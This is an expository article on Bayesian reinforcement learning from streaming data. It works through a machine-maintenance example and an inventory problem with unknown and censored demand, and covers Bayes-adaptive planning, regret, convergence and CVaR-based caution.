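# Reinforcement learning on streaming data: learning an environment's dynamics while acting in it

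## Acting in an environment whose dynamics must be learned

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. An agent takes an action, observes what happens, receives a reward or penalty, and acts again. The agent can be a program that reorders stock, a robot's controller, or a system that picks which patients a clinic should phone. It often starts without knowing how its environment will respond, and learns this only from observations that arrive one at a time as it acts.

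An agent can use such a stream of data in two broad ways. Model-based methods estimate how the environment behaves and then plan with the estimate. Model-free methods learn a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each situation, directly from experience. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) reports some evidence that model-based methods do better with little data, but adds that researchers disagree. Planning with an estimate also exposes the agent to model risk, the possible loss from acting on a wrong model.

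### A decision problem with known dynamics

The standard description of the agent's problem is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the transition dynamics (the probabilities of each next state, given the current state and action), a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward t steps from now counts γᵗ times as much as the same reward now. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, earlier states and actions don't affect the probabilities of the next state.

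Take a workshop machine that begins each day good, worn or broken:

| Condition | Action | Reward that day | Condition next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Run fast | 10 | Good 0.6, worn 0.3, broken 0.1 |
| Good | Run slowly | 4 | Good |
| Worn | Service | 0 | Good |
| Broken | Repair | −20 | Good |

The operator has one real choice, which is how to run the machine when it is good. To compare the two speeds we need the value function V(s), the expected discounted total of all rewards from state s onward. Under the best policy it satisfies the Bellman equation,

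V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ],

where r is the reward, P is the transition probability and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. In words, the value of a state is today's reward plus the discounted value of wherever the machine ends up tomorrow, for the action that makes this total largest.

Let γ be 0.99. Running slowly for ever is worth 4/(1 − 0.99) = 400. For running fast, the equation gives V(good) = 10 + 0.99 × [0.6 V(good) + 0.3 V(worn) + 0.1 V(broken)], V(worn) = 0.99 V(good) and V(broken) = −20 + 0.99 V(good). The solutions are about 574 for a good machine, 569 for a worn one and 549 for a broken one, so the operator should run fast despite the breakdowns. In larger problems a computer usually finds the answer by value iteration, which puts a guess for V into the right-hand side, takes the result as the next guess, and repeats until the values converge.

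### Learning the dynamics from counts

Now suppose the operator knows everything in the table except the three probabilities for a fast run. A Bayesian agent represents this uncertainty as a probability distribution over all possible triples (p₁, p₂, p₃), and so over possible models of the environment. This distribution is called the prior before the agent has seen any data, and the posterior after the agent has updated it on the data.

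When there are finitely many next states, the usual choice is the Dirichlet distribution. It has one positive parameter for each outcome, and for three outcomes its density is proportional to p₁^(α₁−1) × p₂^(α₂−1) × p₃^(α₃−1). It is convenient to update because Bayes' rule reduces to adding one to the parameter that matches the observed transition, as Vlassis, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues explain in a chapter also titled *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*. The mean probability of an outcome is its parameter divided by the sum of all the parameters.

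If the prior is Dirichlet (1, 1, 1) and ten fast runs leave the machine good six times, worn three times and broken once, the posterior is Dirichlet (7, 4, 2). Its means are 7/13, 4/13 and 2/13, or about 0.54, 0.31 and 0.15. The prior has pulled these estimates slightly away from the raw frequencies of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and towards one third each. With more unknowns, the agent keeps a separate list of counts for each pair of state and action.

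The prior (1, 1, 1) carries little information. Its density is flat, so every triple of probabilities is equally plausible at the start, and it counts only as much as three observations in the posterior mean. A prior of (100, 100, 100) has the same mean, but the same ten runs would move the probability of "good" only from 0.333 to 0.342. Flat priors are still used. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026), for example, starts from the two-outcome version when estimating how likely a language model is to solve a given question.

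Although the flat prior carries little information, it is too pessimistic about this machine. It puts the average chance of a breakdown at one in three, but the machine breaks down after only one fast run in ten. The flat prior also leaves everything to be learned from data. A problem with 100 states and 10 actions has 99,000 free transition probabilities, and for this reason Vlassis and colleagues consider learning from scratch intractable for most real-world problems. They recommend putting domain knowledge into the prior, partly so that the agent does not have to discover catastrophic actions by trying them.

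A posterior also separates two kinds of uncertainty: uncertainty about which model is true, called model uncertainty, and chance within a known model. More data can reduce model uncertainty. After ten runs, the posterior standard deviation of the probability of "good" is about 0.13, and after a thousand runs in the same proportions it would be about 0.015. Chance remains however much data is collected. An operator who knew the table exactly would still face a one-in-ten risk of a breakdown after tomorrow's fast run.

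### Observe, update, re-solve, act

An agent that learns a model while using it observes transitions, updates its estimate of the dynamics, computes a new policy from the updated model, and acts on that policy for a while before repeating the cycle. A step is one decision, and a stage, which some papers call an episode or an epoch, is the period between two policy updates. Re-solving means computing the new policy at the start of a stage.

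*EUBRL* (Ma and Lee, 2025) presents this loop as an algorithm that leaves the stage length open. The agent re-solves at each restart in tasks that restart after a fixed number of steps, and after every step in tasks that never restart. *Episodic Bayesian Optimal Control with Unknown Randomness Distributions* (Shapiro, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) uses the same loop for control problems and also allows stages of one step or many.

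The simplest way to re-solve is certainty equivalence, in which the agent acts as if its current best estimate of the model were true. For the machine after ten runs, the agent solves the Bellman equation with 7/13, 4/13 and 2/13 in place of the true probabilities. It estimates a value of about 477 for running fast and 400 for running slowly, so it runs fast. This is the correct choice, even though the estimated value is nearly 100 too low. Another method, posterior sampling, draws a single model from the posterior and plans for that one. Other methods give extra weight to the worst outcomes, for example through CVaR, an average over a chosen share of them. Still others plan against the worst model in a set of possible models, called an ambiguity set.

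### The posterior as part of the state

Certainty equivalence chooses actions without considering that they also produce data. Feldbaum's *Dual control theory. I* (1960) introduced dual control, in which a controller has to steer a system and investigate it at the same time, and the two aims can conflict. *Dual control theory. II* (1960) derived an optimal control algorithm in general form. Feldbaum's *On optimal control of Markov processes* (1962) treated systems whose characteristics vary at random, and found that the optimal controller stores new information while obsolete information degrades. The Dirichlet counts above do not decay, because the method assumes that the true probabilities stay fixed.

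According to Duff and Barto's *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, Bellman and Kalaba recognized in 1959 that the conflict can be resolved in principle by including the posterior in the state. For example, the state "the machine is good" becomes "the machine is good and the counts are (1, 1, 1)". Such a pair of physical state and posterior is called a hyperstate, and the decision problem over hyperstates is the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. *Optimal learning* (Duff, 2002) developed this formulation, and later work generally cites it.

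Nothing about this enlarged problem is unknown. Writing φ for the counts, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues give its Bellman equation as

V(s, φ) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ (φₛₐₛ′ / Σ φₛₐₛ″) V(s′, φ′) ],

where φₛₐₛ′ is the count for the transition from s to s′ under action a, the inner sum adds up the counts for all possible next states, and φ′ is φ with one added to the count for the transition that occurred. The fraction is just the posterior mean. What differs from certainty equivalence is the last term, in which the future value depends on the updated counts. An action that yields useful data leads to hyperstates from which the agent can do better, and the equation credits the action for it. A policy that solves the equation is Bayes-optimal: no other policy earns more on average over the models that the prior allows, weighted by their prior probabilities.

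In the machine example, suppose the agent starts at (good; 1, 1, 1), before any fast runs. Certainty equivalence gives each outcome of a fast run a probability of one third, so it values running fast at about 205 and running slowly at 400. The agent therefore runs slowly, which reveals nothing about fast runs. The counts stay at (1, 1, 1), so the agent faces the same comparison the next day and never runs fast, although running fast is the better policy.

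A crude exploratory rule is to run fast until the first breakdown, then run slowly for ever. Averaged over the flat prior, this rule is worth about 407. That beats 400 because a machine that seldom breaks down stays on the fast setting for a long time, while one that often breaks down is soon switched to the slow setting. The Bayes-optimal policy must be worth at least as much. It cannot reach the 453 or so that an operator told the true probabilities in advance would average over the same prior, because the agent has to give up some reward to learn what this operator already knows. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, note that the two values are equal if, for instance, the prior allows only the true model. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a racing driver on an unfamiliar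 track who drives and brakes a few times to find out how slippery it is, and so loses time in the first trial.

A policy is Bayes-optimal only with respect to a prior, so an agent whose prior is badly wrong can follow the policy exactly and still do poorly. Vlassis and colleagues note this, and add that the policy can rarely be computed exactly.

### Why practical methods hold the posterior fixed

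Each step can end in any of |S| states, and each outcome changes the counts differently. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues give |S|ᵗ as the number of hyperstates reachable at horizon t. With three states, looking twenty steps ahead means considering about 3.5 billion sequences of outcomes, and the choice of actions multiplies that number further.

The figure overstates the difficulty somewhat. Guez and colleagues point out that the order of past transitions does not matter, only how often each occurred. Twenty fast runs of the machine can produce just 231 different sets of counts, so a computer could handle this toy problem. But the saving depends on having so few unknowns. Ten states and two actions give 200 counts to track, and in problems with continuous quantities the posterior becomes a continuous state. *VariBAD* (2019) describes a second obstacle, which is that outside convenient families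 such as the Dirichlet, the posterior is often intractable to compute, even before any planning. Bandit problems, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among options and has no physical state to track, are the well-known exception. Duff and Barto describe how a number computed separately for each option, the Gittins index, identifies the optimal choice.

Researchers have therefore developed approximations. Guez and colleagues search a tree of possible futures. They draw one model from the posterior at the start of each simulated future and keep it to the end, so they don't need to update the posterior during the search. On a standard maze benchmark, with at most 1.5 seconds of planning per step, their method collected a total reward of 965, compared with 818 for the best earlier method they tested. VariBAD trains a neural network in advance on many related tasks so that it needs no planning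 when deployed, while *VariBASed* (2026) combines the learned posterior with planning. Arumugam and Singh (2022) observe in *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction* that most such methods ignore the agent's changing state of knowledge, update it only occasionally, or approximate its effect by random sampling.

Holding the posterior fixed within a stage takes the least computation of these options. The agent plans as though it would never learn anything more, acts for a stage, and then updates the posterior. Each time it replans, it solves an ordinary Markov decision process of the original size. Shapiro and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting policy is suboptimal because the plan ignores the data still to come.

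How much this hurts performance depends on whether the agent's actions affect what it observes. In the setting of Shapiro and colleagues, the agent's actions don't affect the unknown random quantity, and the agent observes it at every step. They prove that the policies converge to the true optimum if the assumed family of distributions contains the true one. In the machine example, however, the operator can learn about fast runs only by running the machine fast. Duff and Barto quote a 1965 report on certainty equivalence by Cozzolino and colleagues, who warn that if a very good policy looks bad at first, it is "entirely possible that this heuristic will never provide the information needed" to recognise it.

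Having some initial data does not remove the danger. Suppose the agent with counts (7, 4, 2), which was correctly running fast, has a breakdown on its next run, as happens in one run in ten. The counts become (7, 4, 3), the estimated value of running fast drops from 477 to 385, and the agent switches to running slowly. The counts then stop changing, so the agent never switches back.

Using a fixed posterior mean also distorts the value of a policy. Under the flat prior, always running fast is worth about 205 on the average model, but about 232 if its value is computed on each possible model and then averaged. The two values differ because the true probabilities, though unknown, stay the same over time. A good machine stays good year after year, and planning with the average model does not account for this.

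Some remedies still re-solve the model with little computation. Ma and Lee change the reward instead of the state. Their agent plans with a weighted average of the estimated reward and a measure of its uncertainty about the model. The weight on uncertainty is large for unfamiliar actions and shrinks as data accumulate, so the agent tries those actions even though it plans with a fixed posterior. The drawback is that someone must choose the scale of the uncertainty term, and Guez and colleagues found that in earlier methods of this kind, the first steps of exploration were very sensitive to the precise form of the uncertainty bonus.

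### Regret

Researchers usually measure performance during learning by regret, the total value an agent loses compared with a policy that is optimal for the true environment. For bandits, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues sum, over all steps, the reward of the best option minus the reward of the option the agent chose. In a Markov decision process, an action may also affect later rewards, so Ma and Lee sum the gaps V*(sₜ) − V^πₜ(sₜ), where V* is the optimal value, πₜ is the agent's policy at step t, and both values refer to the true environment.

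An operator who always runs the machine slowly earns 4 a day, while running it fast earns about 5.7 a day in the long run. The slow operator therefore loses about 1.7 a day, and the total loss, or regret, grows in proportion to time. When an agent learns successfully, its regret grows more slowly than time, so its average loss per step goes to zero. Ma and Lee prove that, for long enough runs, the regret of their method grows in proportion to √(SAT)/(1 − γ)^1.5, up to logarithmic factors, with S states, A actions and T steps. Running four times as long then roughly doubles the regret.

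Regret has limits as a measure of performance. It compares the agent with one that knew the dynamics from the start, so even a Bayes-optimal agent should expect some regret. It also sums all losses, so many small ones can count the same as one large one. Ma and Lee report a second measure, sample complexity, which is the number of steps at which the agent's policy falls short of the optimum by more than a chosen margin. They note that a low score on either measure does not imply a low score on the other. Outside simulations, nobody knows the optimal policy for the true environment, so nobody can compute regret directly from a live deployment.

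### Three meanings of "stable"

People who build learning agents often call a method stable, which can mean three things. It can mean that the total reward varies little when they repeat the experiment with different random seeds. It can also mean that the policy changes little from one stage to the next. In control engineering, it means that the system stays within bounds, such as a room whose temperature never climbs without limit or a robot that does not fall over.

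None of these three kinds of stability implies the others. After its unlucky breakdown, the agent in the workshop never changes its policy again and its machine never leaves the good state, so it is stable in the second and third senses. Its results are unstable in the first sense, because an identical agent that got through its eleventh fast run without a breakdown may keep running fast and earn over 40 per cent more a day. Stability of any kind also doesn't guarantee a good policy. The agent that starts from the flat prior and never tries a fast run is stable in all three senses, earning exactly 4 a day in every repetition, but its regret grows for as long as it operates.

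## A warehouse with unknown demand: re-solving the policy as sales data arrive

A warehouse manager who does not know how much customers will want has an easier problem than the workshop operator, who could learn about fast runs only by making them. The size of an order does not change what customers want, so if the warehouse records every request, including those it cannot fill at once, each period adds one observation of demand, whatever the manager ordered. Shapiro and colleagues use this problem to illustrate episodic Bayesian optimal control, their version of the loop of observing, updating and re-solving. The calculations in the simplest case can be done on a pocket calculator.

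### The best order when demand is known

At the start of each period, the manager sees the stock x and orders u units, which arrive at once and raise the stock to y = x + u. Demand D follows, and the next period starts with y − D. Negative stock means customers are waiting for units from later orders. Ordering costs c = 1 per unit, each leftover unit costs h = 2 per period, each unit that customers are waiting for costs b = 3 per period, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The value function now measures cost, so lower is better.

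The optimal policy is to order up to a fixed level whenever the stock is below it, and otherwise to order nothing. To find the level, suppose the manager raises it by one unit. The extra unit costs 1 today but makes the next order one unit smaller, which saves 0.9 after discounting, so buying it early costs (1 − γ)c = 0.1. If demand falls short of the level, the unit stays on the shelf and costs 2. If demand exceeds the level, the unit saves 3. Writing H(y) for the probability that demand is at most y, the extra unit breaks even when

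0.1 + 2H(y) = 3(1 − H(y)), which gives H(y) = (b − (1 − γ)c)/(b + h) = 2.9/5 = 0.58.

This number is the critical ratio, which means the warehouse should hold enough stock to cover demand in 58 per cent of periods. For exponential demand with mean 10, the probability that demand exceeds y is e^(−y/10). Setting this probability to 0.42 gives a stock level of 10 × 0.8675, or about 8.7. Starting from an empty warehouse, this policy has an expected total discounted cost of about 282.

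### Averaging over the posterior

Now suppose the agent knows that demand is exponential but not its mean. Its prior for the demand rate λ, which is one divided by the mean, is Gamma(1, 1). A Gamma(α, β) distribution has a density proportional to λ^(α−1) × e^(−βλ), and after a demand of d units, Bayes' rule adds 1 to α and d to β. After n demands with total S, the posterior is Gamma(1 + n, 1 + S), so the prior has the same weight as a single observed demand of one unit.

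At stage N, the agent solves the Bellman equation

V_N(x) = min_u E_N[ c(x, u, D) + γ V_N(x + u − D) ],

where c(x, u, D) is the cost of the period. The expectation E_N covers two kinds of uncertainty at once: draw a rate from the posterior, then draw a demand from the exponential distribution with that rate. As before, the posterior stays fixed until the next stage. Shapiro and colleagues suggest that stages could grow longer as the posterior settles.

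In the workshop, averaging over the posterior just meant using the posterior mean of each probability. Here the average of many exponential distributions is not exponential. It has a heavier tail, with P(D > y) = (β/(β + y))^α. Setting this to 0.42 gives the order-up-to level

y_N = β × (0.42^(−1/α) − 1).

Four sales totalling 32 give α = 5, β = 33 and a level of about 6.3. Twenty sales totalling 200 give α = 21, β = 201 and a level of about 8.5. The table also shows the total cost the agent predicts and the true expected total cost if it kept that level forever and mean demand were 10. Both costs assume the warehouse starts empty.

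| Data | Order-up-to level | Predicted cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 sales totalling 32 | 6.3 | 247 | 289 |
| 20 sales totalling 200 | 8.5 | 287 | 282 |
| Distribution known | 8.7 | 282 | 282 |

After four sales the agent greatly underestimates its costs, but its policy costs only about 2 per cent more than the best one. After twenty, its prediction is still off by 5, while the policy costs 0.04 more than the optimum. Total cost is nearly flat around the best level, so a small error in the level raises the cost only in proportion to the square of that error, but this flatness does not reduce errors in the predicted cost.

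Averaging over the posterior can make the agent less cautious about shortages. After four sales its expected demand is 8.25, and a single exponential distribution with that mean would give a stock level of 7.2, compared with 6.3 from averaging. This happens because the small chance of a very large mean raises expected demand more than it raises the 58th percentile. With a critical ratio of 0.95, where shortages are far more expensive than leftovers, averaging gives the higher level, about 27 compared with about 25 from the single exponential. Averaging is the method's only guard against model error. Milz, Shapiro and Zhou (2026), in *Stochastic Optimal Control with Side Information and Bayesian Learning*, point out that a planner could replace the average over the posterior with a risk measure, which would make caution an explicit choice.

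### Why the value functions converge

Let T stand for one Bellman update with the true demand distribution and T_N for one with the averaged distribution. The optimal value function V* satisfies V* = TV*, and likewise V_N = T_N V_N. An update shrinks the largest difference between any two functions by at least the factor γ. Writing ‖·‖ for the largest difference over all stock levels, we get

‖V_N − V*‖ ≤ γ‖V_N − V*‖ + ‖T_N V* − TV*‖,

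and therefore ‖V_N − V*‖ ≤ ‖T_N V* − TV*‖/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, the error in the whole value function is at most ten times the error from using the wrong distribution for a single step. That one-step error vanishes as the posterior concentrates on the true parameter. Shapiro and colleagues prove in this way that the value functions converge with probability one, and that the policies converge to optimal ones.

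The proof assumes bounded costs, but costs in the inventory example are unbounded because exponential demand has no upper limit. Under the Gamma(1, 1) prior with no data, expected demand is infinite. We can still see the convergence from the formula. As n grows, y_N approaches 0.8675 × (1 + S)/(1 + n), and the fraction approaches the true mean.

The rate at which the value functions converge is harder to establish. Shapiro and colleagues treat the optimal cost as a function of the demand distribution and study how it changes when that distribution differs slightly from the true one. They argue that, to first order, this change can be found by recalculating the cost of the true optimal policy under the new distribution, because small changes to an optimal policy hardly affect its cost. By the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, under regularity conditions, the posterior approaches a normal distribution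 whose standard deviation shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/2). The error in the value function therefore shrinks at the same rate, provided the true distribution belongs to the assumed family.

Three steps of this argument are heuristic or rest on assumptions. Keeping the policy fixed requires that the best policies for nearby distributions approach the true optimum. The paper calls this the main technical difficulty and says it can be verified in some cases, such as when there are finitely many states and a compact set of actions. The paper also drops the remainder of the first-order expansion without bounding it for this problem, and assumes that a limit and an integral can be exchanged.

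Milz and colleagues justify the rate more rigorously in a related problem, where demand also depends on an observed condition such as the season. They state the conditions under which the error, multiplied by N^(1/2), approaches a normal distribution. For finitely many states and actions, they prove that the error from using the wrong policy is negligible at this scale. They still assume that the posterior becomes normal, because the theorems they build on for this kind of data cover only one unknown parameter.

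Simulations agree with the predicted rate. Shapiro and colleagues ran the exponential example 200 times with a true mean of 10, adding 20 observations at each stage. They averaged the gap between V_N and V* over stock levels, weighted by how often the optimal policy visits each level. The fitted curve was 9.84 × N^(−0.49), so quadrupling the number of stages roughly halves the gap. In a separate test with a mean demand of 1 and 1,000 runs, the errors after 100 stages closely followed the predicted normal distribution. A version with five products gave similar results. The assumed family was correct in all these tests, so they don't show what happens when it is wrong.

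### When the demand family is wrong

If no member of the assumed family matches the true distribution, the posterior still concentrates on the member with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. This divergence is the average, over demands drawn from the true distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of the true density to the member's density. The value functions and policies then converge to those that would be optimal if this member were the true distribution.

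Among exponential distributions, the closest to the true demand distribution is the one with the same mean. Suppose demand is actually spread evenly between 5 and 15. Its mean is 10, so the agent ends up with the same level as before, 8.7, although the true 58 per cent point is 10.8. Starting from an empty warehouse, keeping the level at 8.7 costs about 172, compared with 161 for the best level, and more data will never remove this 7 per cent difference. The agent would also predict a cost of 282, so a manager who compared predicted with actual costs would soon notice that something was wrong, even though the posterior would be very narrow.

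*Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (2023) shows the same effect in an experiment with five products. Demand for each product was normal with a variance of 1, but the variances assumed by the model could be set to other values. When the assumed variances were nearly correct, fitting the unknown parameter first and optimising afterwards gave the best results, and regret fell as the sample grew. As the assumed variances moved further from 1, this method no longer gave the best results, and its regret stopped falling with more data.

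One remedy, decision-based fitting, is to choose the parameter that leads to the cheapest decisions, even if it describes demand poorly. In the example with evenly spread demand, an exponential distribution with a mean of 12.4 would give the correct level of 10.8. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025) find in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* that decision-based fitting has lower regret than ordinary fitting when the family is wrong, but ordinary fitting can do better when the family is nearly right. In the experiment with five products, however, the regret of decision-based fitting also stopped falling, because one parameter could not correct five levels at once.

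### Reusing cutting planes between stages

Most problems have no formula like the one for y_N, so the agent must solve the Bellman equation numerically at every stage. Shapiro and colleagues do this for problems with convex costs and a next state that depends linearly on the current state and action. The value function is then convex, so for a single product its graph curves upwards like a bowl, and any tangent lies on or below it. The algorithm collects many of these tangents, called cuts or cutting planes, and approximates the value function at each stock level by the highest one.

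Each iteration starts from a trial stock level. The algorithm finds the best order for that level, using a sample of possible demands for the coming period and the existing cuts to estimate all later costs. The resulting cost and its slope define a new cut. A demand drawn at random from the sample then determines the next trial level. The approximation never exceeds the value function of the sampled problem, and simulating the policy gives an estimated upper limit on the optimal cost, so the agent can judge how accurate its solution is by comparing the two.

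When new data change the posterior, the value function changes too, and an old cut may now lie above it in places. To test a cut, the algorithm uses it as the future cost in one Bellman update under the new posterior. If the result is at least as high as the cut at every stock level, the cut is safe to keep. Further updates never lower the result, and they converge to the new value function, so the cut cannot lie above it.

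After four sales, the line 246 − x is a valid cut, just below the table's predicted cost of 247 for an empty warehouse. After twenty sales the predicted cost is 287, of which one period contributes a tenth, or 28.7. Updating the line gives 0.9 × 246 + 28.7 − x, or about 250 − x, for stocks up to the order-up-to level, and something higher for larger stocks. The updated line is above the cut, so the algorithm keeps the cut. The cut 287 − x fits closely after twenty sales, but if later data bring the agent's estimate to the true distribution, one period contributes 28.2 and the update gives 286.5 − x. This is below the cut, so the algorithm discards the cut.

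In the general case, testing each old cut means solving a small linear program. The algorithm can reuse the old demand samples instead of drawing new ones, weighting each by the ratio of the new posterior density to the old. If several cuts pass, the highest of them at each stock level is also a valid lower bound, and the next stage can start from that bound.

With one product and 100 sampled demands, the algorithm converged in about 5 iterations at a discount factor of 0.6 and about 30 at 0.9. When it started from scratch, the initial gap to the correct value function was about 35 at 0.6 and 150 at 0.9. Reusing old cuts reduced these gaps to less than 5 and 30. More than half of the cuts stayed valid in the later stages. With five products and a discount factor of 0.9, more than 80 per cent stayed valid in the last three of five stages. The saving should grow as the posterior settles, since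 successive value functions become more alike. Shapiro and colleagues do not prove how quickly this version of the algorithm converges.

### Comparison with posterior sampling and a shrinking ambiguity set

The same researchers compared their method with two others on a single product with Poisson demand, which takes only whole-number values. The true mean was 5, the costs and prior were the same as above, and every method started with 10 observations. One of the two alternatives used posterior sampling, which plans for a single model drawn from the posterior. The other planned for the worst distribution in an ambiguity set around the current estimate. The set's radius shrank in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of steps so far. The researchers averaged the regret at each step over 500 runs.

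Episodic Bayesian control had the lowest regret when it approximated the posterior with five sampled means, and the second lowest with two. This held both with stages of five steps and with stages that ended only when the posterior variance had fallen enough. The robust method's regret fell much more slowly. The authors suspect its ambiguity set shrank too slowly, which made it too conservative, but they tested only one schedule for shrinking it.

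The exponential example shows the weakness of posterior sampling. After twenty sales totalling 200, averaging over the posterior gives a level of 8.5, while a single draw one standard deviation above or below the posterior mean of the rate gives 6.8 or 10.6. This variation is how posterior sampling explores, but exploring doesn't benefit the agent here.

The comparison has a flaw. According to the paper's appendix, the program set the order-up-to level at the 58th percentile of an average of several Poisson draws, one for each sampled mean. Under the Bellman equation, the correct level is the 58th percentile of a single draw whose mean is picked at random from the sample. An average of several draws varies much less than a single draw. At a critical ratio of 0.58 the resulting error is small. If all five sampled means were 5, the program would set the level at 5.2 instead of the correct 5.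 At a ratio of 0.95, it would set a level below 7 when the correct one is 9. The reported ranking therefore applies to a critical ratio of 0.58 and may not hold for products whose shortages are very expensive.

### Why exploration brings nothing here

In the warehouse, an agent with a level of 2 and an agent with a level of 20 see the same demands and end the period with the same posterior, so neither can learn more about demand by ordering differently. Each can also work out afterwards what any other order would have cost, because it knows how stock and costs respond to demand.

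*Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) turns this reasoning into a regret bound for problems in which all the randomness comes from an observed process that actions do not influence. Over K stages of H steps each, an agent that estimates this process and always takes the action that looks best has regret of at most order H²|Ξ|√K, up to logarithmic factors. Here |Ξ| is the number of possible values of the random quantity. The bound does not depend on the number of stock levels or possible orders. In a small simulated problem with 250 stages, this agent had lower regret than a version that favoured uncertain options.

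The result requires the agent to know everything except the random process. If the agent does not know how the state responds to its actions, or what rewards they bring, every such purely exploiting algorithm has some problem on which its regret grows in proportion to time. The workshop machine shows how this can happen.

### When unmet demand goes unrecorded

Milz and colleagues write that demand "can be directly observed from sales data", which is true if customers leave an order and wait when stock runs out. In many shops they walk out instead, and the records show only the smaller of demand and stock. When everything sells, demand was at least as large as the stock, but how much larger is unknown. Ordering more then produces better data, so the choice of action again affects what can be learned about demand.

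The agent can still update its posterior correctly. As *In-Context Learning for Data-Driven Censored Inventory Control* (2026) explains, an observed demand contributes its density to the likelihood, while a stockout contributes the probability that demand was at least as large as the stock. For exponential demand, a stockout therefore adds the units sold to β but nothing to α. If two of the four sales figures, which total 32, came from stockouts, the posterior is Gamma(3, 33) instead of Gamma(5, 33), and the stock level at the same critical ratio rises from 6.3 to 11.1.

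Treating sales as demand causes an error that more data won't correct. Suppose the goods are perishable, so that the stock each morning equals the order-up-to level. That level is about 0.87 times the average recorded sale. Since no sale can exceed the level, each new record lowers the average, which lowers the level again, and over time both drift towards zero.

An agent with a correct posterior must still decide how much to explore. Lariviere and Porteus showed in *Stalking Information* (1999) that, for a convenient family of demand distributions, the optimal policy stocks more than the current posterior alone would justify. The benefit of doing so is usually tiny. *The Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off in the Newsvendor Problem* (Besbes, Chaneton and Moallemi, 2017) compared the optimal policy for perishable goods with one that ignores the value of information, and found that the difference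 in cost was negligible in most cases, often a fraction of one per cent. The difference became significant only when the agent was very unsure about the distribution, demand itself varied little, and stockouts were likely, all at the same time. The paper also proves that the simpler policy eventually learns the best order.

*On the Hardness of Inventory Management with Censored Demand Data* (2017) estimates that not seeing lost sales costs about ten times as much as ignoring exploration, and concludes that managers should put their effort into measuring lost sales. It also finds that when goods keep from one period to the next, the best order may be larger or smaller than under the simple policy. Posterior sampling can also help, because a high random draw leads to a large order, which reveals more of the demand. *Thompson Sampling for Repeated Newsvendor* (2025) derives regret bounds for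 posterior sampling when lost sales go unrecorded.

These results about simple policies assume that demand follows a known family of distributions. An agent that assumes exponential demand can infer the chance of selling 15 units from days on which it stocked 6. *Towards Optimal Inventory Control under Censored Demand* (2026) notes that without such an assumption, the agent can learn about demand only within the range that its past stock levels covered.

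*Information Limits of Multistage Inventory Control* (2026) calculates how much this can cost. Suppose the records never show sales above 6, but demand could be as high as 15. The records would be identical whether demand were always 6 or always 15, so the agent must choose the same order in both cases. Any order above 6 leaves unsold stock if demand is 6, and any order below 15 loses sales if demand is 15. With a cost of 2 per leftover unit and 3 per unit short, the expected loss in the worse case is at least 9 per period, however many records the agent has.

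Even records that include every possible value of demand may not reveal how likely each value is. *The Data Debt of Stockouts* (Chen, Jin and Qin, 2026) describes an item whose demand is either zero or one. In its long-run records, demand is zero in 20 per cent of periods, one in another 20 per cent, and hidden in the remaining 60 per cent because there was no stock. Managers often stock more when they expect a busy day, and the records may not include that forecast. The hidden periods may therefore not resemble the visible ones, as they would if the item had been stocked at random. To allow for this, Chen and colleagues let the odds of zero demand in the hidden periods be anything from 1:11 to 11:1. The overall probability of zero demand could then be as low as 0.25 or as high as 0.75.

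Placing an order costs 0.30, a leftover unit 0.20 and a lost sale 0.80. If the probability of no demand is 0.25, ordering costs 0.35 on average and not ordering costs 0.60. If it is 0.75, ordering costs 0.45 and not ordering costs 0.20. The better decision therefore depends on this probability, and the wrong one costs an extra 0.25 in either case. Collecting more records of the same kind won't show which decision is right, because the uncertainty comes from how the earlier manager chose the stock.

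## Learning cautiously from data that another policy collects

The stockout records in the last example reflected an earlier manager's choices, and whoever used them had to accept the gaps. Some learners are designed to use data that another policy collects. For example, a planner may develop a new ordering rule on a computer while the warehouse keeps following the old rule and sends its records every week. The old rule is then the behaviour policy, the policy that generates the data. Wang and Zhou (2023), in *Bayesian Risk-Averse Q-Learning with Streaming Observations*, study a learner that trains in a simulator and improves the simulator with batches of field data from a behaviour policy it does not control. They recommend this arrangement where experiments on the real system are expensive or frequent policy changes could destabilise it.

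A learner that relies on data collected by another policy cannot try actions itself to fill gaps in the data. To guard against model error, it judges each action by how well that action performs under the less favourable models that are consistent with the data.

### VaR and CVaR over the posterior

Suppose an agent draws five models from its posterior and computes an action's value under each. The values are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, which average 5. Another action has a value of 4 under every model. An agent that averages over the posterior takes the first action.

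A cautious agent looks at the lower end of the list. Value at risk (VaR) with tail share α is the smallest value z for which the probability of getting z or less is at least α. CVaR is the average of the outcomes in that lower tail. With a tail share of 0.4, the tail contains the values 2 and 4, so VaR is 4 and CVaR is 3. The sure 4 is now the better choice under CVaR, while the two actions are equal under VaR.

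A smaller tail share means more caution. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) notes that CVaR is the ordinary average at a tail share of 1 and approaches the worst case as the share approaches 0. Some papers use the opposite convention, in which a higher level means more caution. Their levels are converted to tail shares here.

VaR ignores how bad the outcomes below it are. If the lowest of the five values were −98 instead of 2, VaR would still be 4, but CVaR would fall from 3 to −47. Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, prove that a very unlikely outcome can move CVaR by any amount if it is extreme enough, while VaR barely moves as long as the outcome's probability is smaller than the tail share. They add that some authors consider this sensitivity an advantage of CVaR because it accounts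 for large possible losses.

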